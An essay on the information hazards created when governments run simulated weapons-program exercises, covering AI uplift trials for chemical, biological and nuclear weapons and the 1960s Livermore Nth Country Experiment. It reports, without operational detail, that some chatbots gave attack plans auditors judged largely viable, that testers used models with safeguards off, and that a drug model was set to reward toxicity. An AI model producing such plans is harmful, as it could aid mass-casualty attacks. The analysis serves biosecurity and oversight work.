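# Information hazards created by simulated weapons program exercises

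## What a weapons program red cell is and what it leaves behind

A weapons program red cell is a team of specialists who play the scientists and planners of a state that wants a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. They write a plan but build nothing, and other specialists judge how far the plan would have got. The name comes from American intelligence. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* recounts that the CIA set up a unit called the Red Cell after September 2001. "Red teaming" is the wider practice. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, take it to mean simulating an adversary's decisions or behaviour and measuring the results in order to improve defence. AI companies often use the phrase more loosely, for any attempt by experts to make a model misbehave.

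Governments now have a new reason to be interested in such exercises, which could show whether AI models would speed up a foreign weapons program. But a realistic exercise produces a realistic plan, so a government can end up holding papers and computer records that a hostile state would like to have.

### Why a government would run one

Most public testing of AI models concerns novices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A state would staff a weapons program with experts, so a defence ministry wants to know whether AI helps people who already have doctorates, laboratories and a budget.

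*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced infrastructure. In a hypothetical example, a novice who moves from 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale triples their score but still has nothing that works. An expert team that moves from 8 to 9 improves by only an eighth, but that improvement may cover the hard part of the work.

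Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for roughly this case, called CB-2. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team trying to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed, but objected that the conclusion rested on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check.

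A company cannot easily settle the matter alone, because much of the knowledge needed to grade the answers is secret. Nuclear specialists told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that progress was difficult without access to highly classified information, according to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The forum studied the security of nuclear sites and materials instead, which leaves the question of a state's own program unanswered. In 2024, the US Energy Department began a classified report on AI and nuclear threats, according to FedScoop's *DHS official*.

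A state-level exercise therefore needs cleared experts, people a government has vetted and allowed to see classified information. Even with a clearance, they may see only the information their work requires, a rule called need to know. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes tighter limits under Special Access Programs, the Defense Department's protocols for its most sensitive secrets. In the most closely held of these programs, the defence secretary may restrict what Congress learns to a handful of committee leaders and staff. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security advised giving training on specific threats to AI evaluators who undergo background checks or obtain clearances.

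### How an exercise runs

The organisers start by writing a task that specifies a fictional state, its resources, a deadline and the weapon it wants. They can instead choose a benign proxy task that calls on the same skills. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group gave five teams 16 hours to devise a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The resulting plans would not arm anyone, but organisers must infer a model's skill with weapons from its skill with the proxy. Ackerman and colleagues doubt that this inference is always safe. They argue that the public literature on recognised weapon agents differs from the literature on their stand-ins, so a model's skill with one may not match its skill with the other. A government that wants to measure weapons skill directly therefore has a reason to set the real task.

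The organisers then choose the participants and the model. If the model refuses to answer, they learn about its safeguards but little about its abilities, so they prefer a version with the safeguards off. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give models in that state to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main testing unit.

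The organisers then split the participants into a group with AI and a comparison group without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do at the task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such a trial. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Both groups had the internet, and one also had Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The Claude 4 groups scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The participants were contractors, though, in groups of 8 to 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

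Groups of that size can show only large effects. With nine people on each side, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.47 standard deviations (the square root of 2/9). Ordinary differences between people can therefore hide a true gain much smaller than one standard deviation. Cleared weapon specialists are far scarcer than contractors, so this problem would probably be worse in a state-level exercise.

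Choosing a baseline is also awkward. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, measures uplift against what people can achieve with publicly available research and tools. That baseline is reasonable for a lone attacker but too low for a state, whose scientists have their own secret files and colleagues. A fair comparison group would need some of those files, so the exercise would start with hazardous material as well as produce it. The AI group also may not outperform the comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

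Many tests have no comparison group working without AI and rely instead on informed opinions about how such a group would have done. All five teams in the crop exercise had AI, and the evidence of uplift was that seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without it. Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, produced similar evidence. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company as reporting that 13 of 16 participants on one task and 14 of 16 on another said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders guessed that reproducing the work without AI would take 15 working days, while the same guess for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

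Graders usually score how much the model contributed separately from whether the plan would work. Anthropic's uplift scale for expert testers runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer). Its feasibility scale runs from 0 to 3, where 3 means that a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes. The biologists' median uplift score for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Scores depend a good deal on the grader. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0.

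The exercise ends with a report to the officials who asked the question. The report may need only a few pages, and it will omit most of what the exercise produced.

### What exists afterwards

At the end of a realistic exercise the government holds several things that did not exist at the start:

- The plans, one from each team, with the steps in order and the choices between alternatives already made.
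- The transcripts, meaning everything the participants asked the model and everything it answered, including files and tool use. Experts asked the questions, and with the safeguards off the model may have given answers that its public version would withhold.
- The graders' corrections, which mark where each plan would fail and may explain why.
- The scores, which rank the plans and often their separate steps.
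- The list of sources that turned out to be useful, cut down from a much larger pile that did not.
- The knowledge in the heads of participants, graders and organisers, which no one can delete.

The corrections may be short, but they deserve close attention. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1's first plans were optimistic and that some of its yield and dose figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A raw AI-assisted plan may therefore contain faults that would waste a hostile program's time, and a grader who does the job properly finds and records them.

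Scores can also be hazardous, though less obviously, because they can identify the most dangerous material. In their pilot, Ackerman and colleagues put 1,010 questions about biological threats to a model and had 15 specialists rate 942 of the answers on five scales, one of which measured how hazardous each answer would be if it became public. The team compiled the ratings in a common spreadsheet. Anyone who sorted such a file by hazard rating could quickly find the worst material in the collection. The team also observed that its question set carried less risk because it came without model answers. A full exercise lacks that protection because its purpose is to produce answers.

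The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information only has to be capable of spreading, a plan locked in a safe already qualifies. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes an error in the plan but can include the correction written beside it.

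Three entries in Bostrom's typology of information hazards cover most of what a red cell leaves behind. One is the data hazard, where the danger lies in specific details, and Bostrom's examples include the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The plans, the corrections and much of the transcripts are data hazards.

An idea hazard does not depend on technical detail. A general idea may be enough for a developer who can work out the rest, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. A one-line finding that a team succeeded by an unexpected route could therefore be hazardous even after an editor had removed every technical word.

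An attention hazard arises when someone points to facts that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from and little guidance about which would work, so anyone who narrows the search saves them effort. The list of useful sources narrows the search, even though every item on it may be in a library. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they had tested because of a similar worry. The model refused few requests, and publishing its name along with its performance could have led a malicious reader to it.

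Bostrom catalogued information hazards without trying to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. His typology is therefore useful for classifying the contents of the safe, but not for judging whether the exercise was worth running.

### Why a plan is not a weapon

Somebody still has to carry out the plan with real materials and equipment, and recover when a step fails. This depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Anthropic's 2025 article gives as examples the subtle visual cues a laboratory worker uses to judge the timing of a reaction and the received wisdom that written protocols leave out.

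The size of this barrier is disputed. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic, harmless procedures. Claude gave no detectable advantage, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The company took this as a hint that a lack of tacit knowledge might hold people back less than many had thought, though a trial with so few people and such simple tasks is weak evidence either way. Tests of written plans give more support to those who doubt that the barrier is small. In one trial from Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable, according to the summary in *CB Threat Models*.

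A state can turn a plan into a weapon more easily than an amateur can, because it can employ people who already have the hands-on skills and can keep trying after failures. The same stolen plan might be useless to a small group but save an established program months of work, so the likely reader matters as much as the text when a government decides how closely to guard it.

### The public record

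As of early December 2026, there is no known public account of a complete state-level exercise of this kind with AI. In such an exercise, cleared experts would play a national weapons program, some with a model and some without, and graders with access to the secrets would compare the results.

Several tests come close to it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude in a top secret environment in April 2024. Its experts tested what the model would reveal, not how much better a team performs with its help. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, published a test in which investigators got attack plans from four chatbots and auditors found the plans "largely viable". However, the plans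 were for attacks in American cities, and the test had no comparison group. Anthropic questioned whether AI had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the auditors conceded that a controlled comparison would have been useful, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

A government could have run the full exercise without leaving a public trace. CAISI's agreements with developers, signed in May 2026, allow for testing in classified settings. The following month, administration officials told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported. The public evidence comes from partial AI tests like these and from older exercises without AI, especially the one the Livermore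 weapons laboratory in California began in 1964.

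## The Nth Country Experiment and how its results were handled

By 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about which would be next. Analysts called this the "Nth country problem", where N was the number of nuclear powers there might eventually be. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964 Livermore began an experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature.

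The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtains and publishes government records, has assembled most of the public evidence. According to the Archive, historians still have more to learn about why Livermore's managers sponsored the experiment. Livermore worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that then ran the American nuclear weapons laboratories, but popular accounts often name the wrong sponsor. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits the Pentagon. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, corrected a newspaper article that called the experiment an Army project.

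### The designers and their three person-years

The laboratory began the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson of Berkeley and David Pipkorn of the University of Illinois. Both had one-year postdoctoral appointments and agreed to spend half their time on it. Robert Selden, who had a recent doctorate from the University of Wisconsin and was serving as an Army officer, joined full time in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, so Dobson and Selden finished the design.

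Livermore wanted people who knew physics but not weapons. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, coordinated the technical correspondence, and his *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967) includes the participants' own account of how little they had known beforehand. Selden recalled trying hard at his interview to bring up all the nuclear physics he could think of, and finding it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little there was.

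The three physicists were still unusually good. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A government seeking nuclear weapons could probably find people of that quality, so their ability does little to weaken the experiment as a study of states, though it makes the results weaker evidence about amateurs.

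Livermore expected the work to take a year, but the designers did not submit the complete draft of their final report until December 1966. In April 1967, laboratory staff told them to assume that the device had been tested and gave them results. The designers had put in about three person-years by the end of 1966. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that almost half of that time went into the final report and other documents.

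Writing the documentation also affected the design. The designers found that preparing their main report, which took about four months, improved their own understanding. They had a complete early design in December 1965, and later thought they would have submitted something at that level if they had known how long the rest would take. They continued because they felt a credible design had to work. An organiser who requires thorough documentation from a red cell may therefore get a better, and so more dangerous, plan.

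The exercise covered design only. Livermore set aside the problem of producing nuclear material, and the rules let the designers assume that someone else would solve any fabrication problems. The nuclear historian Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, stresses that they did not build a bomb in any sense, despite what the headlines implied.

### Keeping the laboratory's secrets from the designers

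Livermore had to keep the designers' work secret, as any weapons laboratory would. It also had to keep its own secrets from the designers, because a few good hints could have ruined the experiment. Most of the unusual rules served this second purpose.

The designers received Q clearances, which the AEC required for access to nuclear weapon secrets, even though the experiment depended on their not seeing any. American law treated most information about nuclear explosives as secret regardless of who developed it, so the physicists needed clearances for their own work.

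Dobson and Selden worked inside the laboratory's fence and recorded their daily progress in classified notebooks. A. J. Hudgins acted as their contact so that they would not have to deal with people who knew about weapon design. The location made their papers easy to guard but put the two men among colleagues who handled real secrets. They therefore listed the buildings they had entered, the open days they had attended and every incident that might have revealed a secret to them.

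Most of the incidents were small. Selden once heard people in the next office start to discuss a problem at the blackboard, decided to leave, and later asked one of them to warn him next time. The colleague agreed and remarked that listening would probably have disqualified Selden from the experiment. On another evening, a colleague asked the designers to lock up a classified document in an envelope. They did, and never found out what it was about. They also wondered about an odd paperweight on a physicist's desk but did not want to ask what it was.

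In the most instructive case, a department secretary rushed around collecting copies of a seminar notice, apparently because someone had handed them out before they were declassified. The designers concluded from the commotion that the subject mattered to the laboratory. Dobson similarly noticed that a casual remark that would have meant nothing from an outsider became a possible leak when the speaker was known to understand weapons. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, created here by the people trying to contain the information.

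None of the incidents in the released text looks serious enough to explain the designers' success. But government reviewers cut several passages, so outsiders cannot tell how free of such incidents the experiment was.

The oversight committee discussed the substance of the work with the designers only in writing. According to Dobson and colleagues, this was to prevent raised eyebrows and surprised expressions from showing the designers which of their ideas were good. To get a calculation or an experiment, the designers had to write a specific request, and laboratory staff answered only what they had asked. The staff compared themselves to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston, but does not mention that the tourist is driving the other way.

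Because of this rule, the designers spent a great deal of time wording requests and working out what the answers meant. Early on, they postponed or dropped some questions because they did not want to look foolish in front of senior staff. Frank thought they also missed the benefit of defending their ideas before a larger group of equally talented colleagues. A real program would have had such a group, so in this respect the experiment probably understated what a state could do. But the designers could also send calculations to Livermore's computers, which few new nuclear powers of the 1960s could have matched.

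Written contact also left a complete record, which made the result believable. The organisers required that they be able to identify every unclassified source, and they wanted as much of the progress as possible on paper. Without those records, nobody could have checked the claim that open literature was enough. But the same records would have given a foreign program a tested reading list and a history of which questions to ask and in what order. Livermore probably could not have made the result checkable without creating this risk. A government that keeps full transcripts of an AI exercise, so that graders can see what the model contributed, takes the same risk.

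The restrictions continued after the design was finished. Dobson and Selden gave briefings across the government, where audiences could ask only questions that neither revealed nor implied anything classified. Frank told listeners that the laboratory wanted to keep the pair in their "unclassified" state. That made sense, because their answers were useful as evidence only while they rested on open sources. The ban ended in September 1968, when laboratory staff asked the leading questions that earlier audiences had been told to avoid.

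### When the designers learned the result, and what it was

Accounts differ on how long the designers waited to hear whether their design would work. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that they found out only after their last briefing at Livermore, when Frank took them aside and said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The National Security Archive follows this version.

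The documents written at the time do not fit this account well. Frank reports, as do Dobson and colleagues, that the laboratory gave the designers the results of the hypothetical test in the spring of 1967, before the tour began. The briefing included a part on how those results had changed the designers' understanding. On April 10, 1967, the committee also held a small party for them with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club", which suggests that their design had succeeded.

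The contemporary documents are better evidence for the date than a memory from more than thirty years later. Both versions could still be partly true. The April results may have been figures delivered as part of the exercise, with Frank's blunt comparison coming a year or so later. This is a guess, because the government has withheld the results. The documents do establish that there was a delay before the designers could talk freely with people who knew how real weapons worked.

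It is also unclear how well the design would have performed. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, wrote a critique for the official summary. They had computer codes that the designers lacked, and their calculations disagreed with some of the designers' figures. They called confidence in the expected yield (the size of the explosion) "unwarranted". Reviewers have removed almost everything else that would show how serious the disagreement was.

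Wellerstein concluded from this in 2012 that there was no evidence that the design was either a success or a failure. He guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He thought it unwarranted, and possibly misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He gave little weight to the Hiroshima comparison, because an order of magnitude covers a very wide range.

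Documents that the Archive published in 2025 weaken part of this argument. Wellerstein had found no sign in the summary that anyone except the designers expected the device to work. It now appears that Frank routinely told cleared audiences that the experiment had succeeded. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Fulton (1967), a State Department official, called the result a workable design, but he had just attended the briefing and was probably repeating what he had heard. Livermore very likely believed that the device would have produced a militarily useful explosion, since that was the goal it had set. The size of the explosion Livermore expected, and how confident it was in that estimate, are still secret.

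### What people could say about it

Frank told briefing audiences that two facts were unclassified: the experiment had used only unclassified sources, and it had succeeded. Almost any elaboration, he said, was Secret Restricted Data. Restricted Data is the US legal category for information on nuclear weapon design and the production of nuclear weapon material, and Secret was the level of protection. The rule applied to the briefing itself, although everything in it came from open publications, and someone had joked that its proper classification was "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

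The rule was easy to remember, and nobody had to decide case by case which technical details were harmless. It also let officials cite the central finding when discussing proliferation without sharing a classified report.

The two facts made public probably revealed little. Burr recounts that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the big secret was that the bomb had gone off. By 1967 five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The Livermore experiment also showed that a small team could produce a credible design without stealing anything. That might have encouraged a hesitant government, but it didn't explain how to produce the design. In Bostrom's terms, the laboratory withheld the data and released an idea hazard, which was weak by then.

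The rule also harmed public understanding. It allowed the release of the alarming half of the result but kept secret nearly everything that would help people judge it, including the critique, the help the designers had received and Frank's doubt that any three physicists could have managed it. Some of this emerged decades later, long after the simple version had spread. Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. The experiment cannot support so broad a claim, because it involved one hand-picked team with a leading weapons laboratory doing its calculations.

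### Reports, briefings and copies

The three person-years produced four official reports, all of them Secret Restricted Data, though their titles were unclassified:

- The designers' own report of December 1966, which contains the full physics.
- Frank's summary of March 1967, with the critique and a series of technical appendices.
- A volume of supporting documents from October 1967, which reproduces the written questions and answers between the designers and the committee.
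- The report on "postshot activities" of April 1969, with an edited transcript of the briefing and a long set of questions and answers.

Livermore also videotaped the briefing and kept the tape in its instructional television library for "qualified viewers".

Dobson and Selden tried out the briefing at Livermore and at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that advised the military. They then took it to Washington, where they briefed the AEC, the CIA, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US Intelligence Board and the congressional committee on atomic energy, among others. In the summer of 1968 they gave the final version to the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. They presented it as a news program in the style of Huntley and Brinkley, NBC's evening news anchors, and played representatives of the Nth country's atomic energy commission.

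During the briefing tour, the speakers dropped much of the physics and spent more time on the basic ideas and the reasons for their decisions. This may have made the talk easier for diplomats to follow, but it could still have done harm, because a foreign designer who already knew the physics might have found the reasoning more useful than the equations. The laboratory kept the briefing at the same classification throughout the tour.

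Fulton's memo shows that one of these audiences was interested in export controls. On December 5, 1967, while arranging a session for the following week, he wrote to a superior that the results had fairly serious implications for those controls. He summarized the finding in only a few sentences, saying that three young physicists had worked for about three years with no classified information and some use of Livermore's computers. He also warned that the briefing would include internal weapons design information, so everyone attending would need AEC clearances.

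Export control officials needed to know what a country could learn from published work and how confident Livermore was, but they arguably did not need the design information. Some technical discussion might have helped them judge that confidence, and cleared officials could at least ask about it. Still, the laboratory seems to have checked clearances carefully, with less sign that it considered whether each audience needed the details.

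The tour also generated new material. Audiences asked nearly a hundred questions that Livermore thought worth listing, and the designers wrote considered answers for the 1969 report. One person asked what information they would now tell their spies to steal. Others asked what sort of library the work required and whether any document had been particularly misleading. These are sensible questions for an intelligence analyst, but honest answers would also make an excellent guide for a rival program, and reviewers have kept the answers secret. Meanwhile, the overseeing committee had set the designers further problems after they submitted the final report, to explore other aspects of the Nth country problem. The amount of hazardous information therefore kept growing for at least a year after the design was complete.

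Livermore numbered the copies of its reports on the experiment. The original distribution list for the 1967 summary runs to copy 84. The laboratory made 109 copies of the 1969 report, kept 77 for internal distribution, and sent the other 32 to recipients that included the AEC, Los Alamos, Sandia, Rand, the Defense Department and the White House science advisers. The congressional committee's copy has a cover sheet that anyone who read any part of the report was supposed to initial and date. The sheet lists about two dozen members and staff.

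Because the originals were numbered, the laboratory knew who had received each one and had a record to check if a copy went missing. Livermore still made more copies of the summary in 1988, sent one to the Los Alamos reports library in 1993 and another to Sandia's technical library in 1994, more than 25 years after the experiment. The public documents do not explain these requests or show whether anyone recalled or destroyed the old copies.

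### Where the designers took their knowledge

Livermore closed the experiment in September 1968 with a series of planned events. The designers discussed their understanding of nuclear explosives with the committee and the laboratory's directors. In return, the laboratory shared many of the secrets it had kept from them for four years. They received a summary of current American weapons technology and a history of its development, and they visited the Nevada Test Site, where the United States tested its weapons.

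For Selden this was a sensible start to a new job. He joined the Livermore division that designed fission weapons, later worked at Los Alamos, and became the Air Force's chief scientist. He could use what he knew in classified work, and he stayed bound by the classification rules. Hiring the members of a red cell is a reasonable way for an organiser to contain the knowledge it produces.

Dobson also took part in most of the closing events before leaving to teach physics, and he made his career at Beloit College in Wisconsin. Under a strict need-to-know rule, someone about to leave for a college did not require a survey of current weapons technology. Livermore may have considered the events a fair reward for four years of deliberate ignorance, or may have wanted his reactions. There is no public sign that this caused any harm.

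Both men spoke to journalists in the early 2000s. They described how they had worked together, some of the open sources they had used and Frank's verdict on the design. They also said they worried about nuclear terrorism, which Selden thought possible for a group with real technical skill and ample resources. The interviews are the most vivid public account of the experiment and the only version of its result that anyone outside the system has heard. They also put in print a few details of the kind that government reviewers had tried to remove from the reports.

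### What the government has released

The Energy Department, which inherited the weapons laboratories, released a heavily redacted version of Frank's summary in 1995 after the National Security Archive requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The release attracted wide attention only in 2003, when the press interviews appeared and the Archive put the document online. This is probably why some accounts give 2003 as the date of declassification. On January 23, 2025, the Archive published the 1969 report, which was even more heavily redacted, together with Fulton's memo.

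Reviewers removed most of the design, nearly all the technical appendices and the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable. Burr thought they plainly wanted to avoid increasing anyone's confidence in their ability to develop a weapon, and found that hard to criticise. The case for withholding the critique is especially strong because Eby and Germain made their corrections with codes that a new nuclear power would have lacked. Even a verdict without details might help a weapons developer, who would otherwise have to spend money finding out whether the design works. Withholding the verdict also prevents historians from knowing whether the design would have worked, and the experiment's most quoted result rests on a remark that Dobson remembered.

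The reviewers also removed the whole bibliography, which was four pages long and still classified in 2026, according to Nautilus. Every item on it was unclassified, so the list was sensitive only as an attention hazard. Some of the sources are now known because the designers discussed them with journalists, and at least one title survived in the text of the released summary. The part of the list that is still hidden is presumably less useful than it was in 1967, although nobody without access to it can say how much less.

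The cuts are inconsistent. The released version of the summary includes a basic choice the designers made and their reasons for it. The National Security Archive suspects that the 1969 report also discussed this choice, in a passage that reviewers removed. It thinks the reviewers probably removed too much, and it has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld information it had already released. The appeal was pending in January 2025.

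Redacting a fact that is already public protects nothing. If two versions are redacted in different places, a reader can sometimes use one to fill a gap in the other. The department cannot take back what it released in the 1990s, and a reviewer working on a different report thirty years later may not know what an earlier reviewer released. Because four reports on the experiment overlap, the department has to make the same decision correctly several times.

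The designers' own report, which contains the full physics, has not been released in any form. Durso (2019) requested it from the National Nuclear Security Administration under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials found the document, warned that a declassification review would take a long time, and asked whether the public summary would be enough. Durso asked them to go ahead with the review and later wrote to ask whether it was still under way.

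## How an exercise adds to what is already public

The designers' report that the US government still withholds is based on published sources. A red cell with an AI model could also base its plans on published sources, if the organisers kept secret files out of the exercise. Someone might therefore object that such plans reveal nothing new, because a hostile state could read the same papers and perhaps use the same model.

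Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, propose that information is high risk only if it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available. A fact from a textbook doesn't meet this standard. But during an exercise, the participants choose one path among many and join facts from scattered sources. The graders then correct errors, judge whether the plan would work and rank the remaining obstacles. Any of these additions could meet the standard, even if every source for the plan is in a public library.

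### Choosing one path

A hypothetical program with eight stages and four plausible options at each would have 4⁸, or 65,536, possible plans. A good scientist would rule out most of them quickly, but a program could still spend months on the rest. Anyone who stole a finished plan from an exercise would start with a path that trained people had already preferred.

There is some historical evidence that adversaries take such hints. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to a fellow al-Qaeda leader about chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as saying that the group "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The two men started a weapons program the next month, with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. The message is good evidence that attention can create interest, but such a small program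 is little evidence of whether it creates capability. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan, which took Western powers' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that the weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them.

In both cases the hint was very general, but a red cell's plan, or a careless description of it, would be far more specific. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) describes how scientists published methods for assembling a virus and journalists then explained what else the methods made possible. In Esvelt's view, the coverage efficiently spread true information that someone might use to cause harm.

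Organisers can make some of the choices themselves. In the study behind *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights told participants which type of weapon, which agent and which target to plan for. This made the plans easier to compare, but the study could not show whether the model helps people make those choices. Assigning these choices also does not remove the hazard if the organisers have chosen well, because the instructions then contain the most useful choices.

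### Joining scattered facts

Two published facts can imply a third that nobody has noticed. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, studied how this happens in medicine. One group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other changes. Another reported that patients with Raynaud's disease, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson put the findings together in 1986 and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Two years later, medical researchers reported the first clinical trial to show a benefit.

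The number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature. A hundred specialties form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and a thousand form 499,500. A weapons program also draws on fields whose specialists rarely read each other's work, so a red cell that brings them together could easily produce a combination that no one has published.

These combinations are only hypotheses at first. Swanson and Smalheiser presented seven examples as leads worth investigating, and stressed that recognising a meaningful link takes considerable expertise. One of their links suggested that a drug thought to protect against Alzheimer's disease might make some patients worse. A red cell's participants could likewise discover that two steps which look fine separately do not work together, and that finding would also be useful to a hostile program.

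### Corrections, a verdict and a ranking

The graders assess the whole plan and leave a detailed record of which steps are weak and which ones experts disagree about. In the Amazon study, technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each step and estimated its chance of success. They and a separate group of operational experts also estimated the whole plan's chance of success. If two graders differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points, the organisers brought in another expert.

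The hazard of a correction depends on how the grader writes it. A comment that a step would fail saves a hostile program from wasting time on that step, but the program still has to find an alternative. A grader who explains the failure and supplies the alternative has improved the plan. Organisers usually need only the first kind of comment to measure uplift, so they can tell graders to score errors without fixing them.

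Even without further detail, a verdict that a plan would work could help a hostile program, as with the Livermore design. Such a verdict is also the easiest of an exercise's additions to overrate. The Amazon team points out that nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert forecasts. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. A stolen verdict that was too optimistic could mislead a hostile state.

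A weapons program can use a ranking of obstacles to decide where to put its best people and most of its money. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous because they reduce the remaining difficulty most. The hardest piece may be a technique with many uses or the tacit knowledge needed to apply it. Defenders want the same ranking so they can see where misuse might become easier. In 2016 the US Defense Department and other agencies asked the National Academies to assess how people might misuse synthetic biology. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* explains that the resulting framework helps analysts identify bottlenecks and notice when new technology removes them. An AI exercise also shows which obstacles a model helps people overcome, because it compares groups working with and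 without the model. This can help defenders choose which safeguards to strengthen, but it can also help a hostile program choose which steps to give to a model.

### Many plans and few graders

AI makes it easy to write another plan, which changes the value of a grade. In an invented example, a red cell uses a model to draft 200 plans, ten of which would work. A thief who tried them in random order would need an average of about 18 attempts, or (200 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1), to find a plan that works. Now suppose that graders approve eight of the ten good plans and wrongly approve 19 of the 190 bad ones. The thief would then have 27 approved plans to try and would need an average of about three attempts.

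Most of the plans these graders approve would fail, but the graders still save the thief five-sixths of the work. Real scientists would not choose at random, so the saving is smaller for a program with good experts of its own and largest for one that cannot judge the plans itself.

A thief with a comparable model could also generate a similar set of plans without stealing anything. Experienced graders are much harder to obtain, especially if their judgement depends on secret knowledge. The Amazon study had 527 participants or teams and 67 expert graders, and each plan was graded four to six times. Even at one plan per team, that is at least 2,108 gradings, or more than 30 per expert. The study says that the cost of grading limits how far the method can grow, and suggests that AI systems could give preliminary scores for experts to check. If AI graders became reliable, a hostile program could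 use them too, and stolen grades would be less valuable.

Drug discovery researchers gave an early demonstration of how easily AI can generate candidate chemical weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited a small North Carolina company to speak about how others might misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company took their AI model for designing drugs, which normally penalised predicted toxicity, and set it to reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules it predicted would be more toxic. They published the result with two co-authors in 2022.

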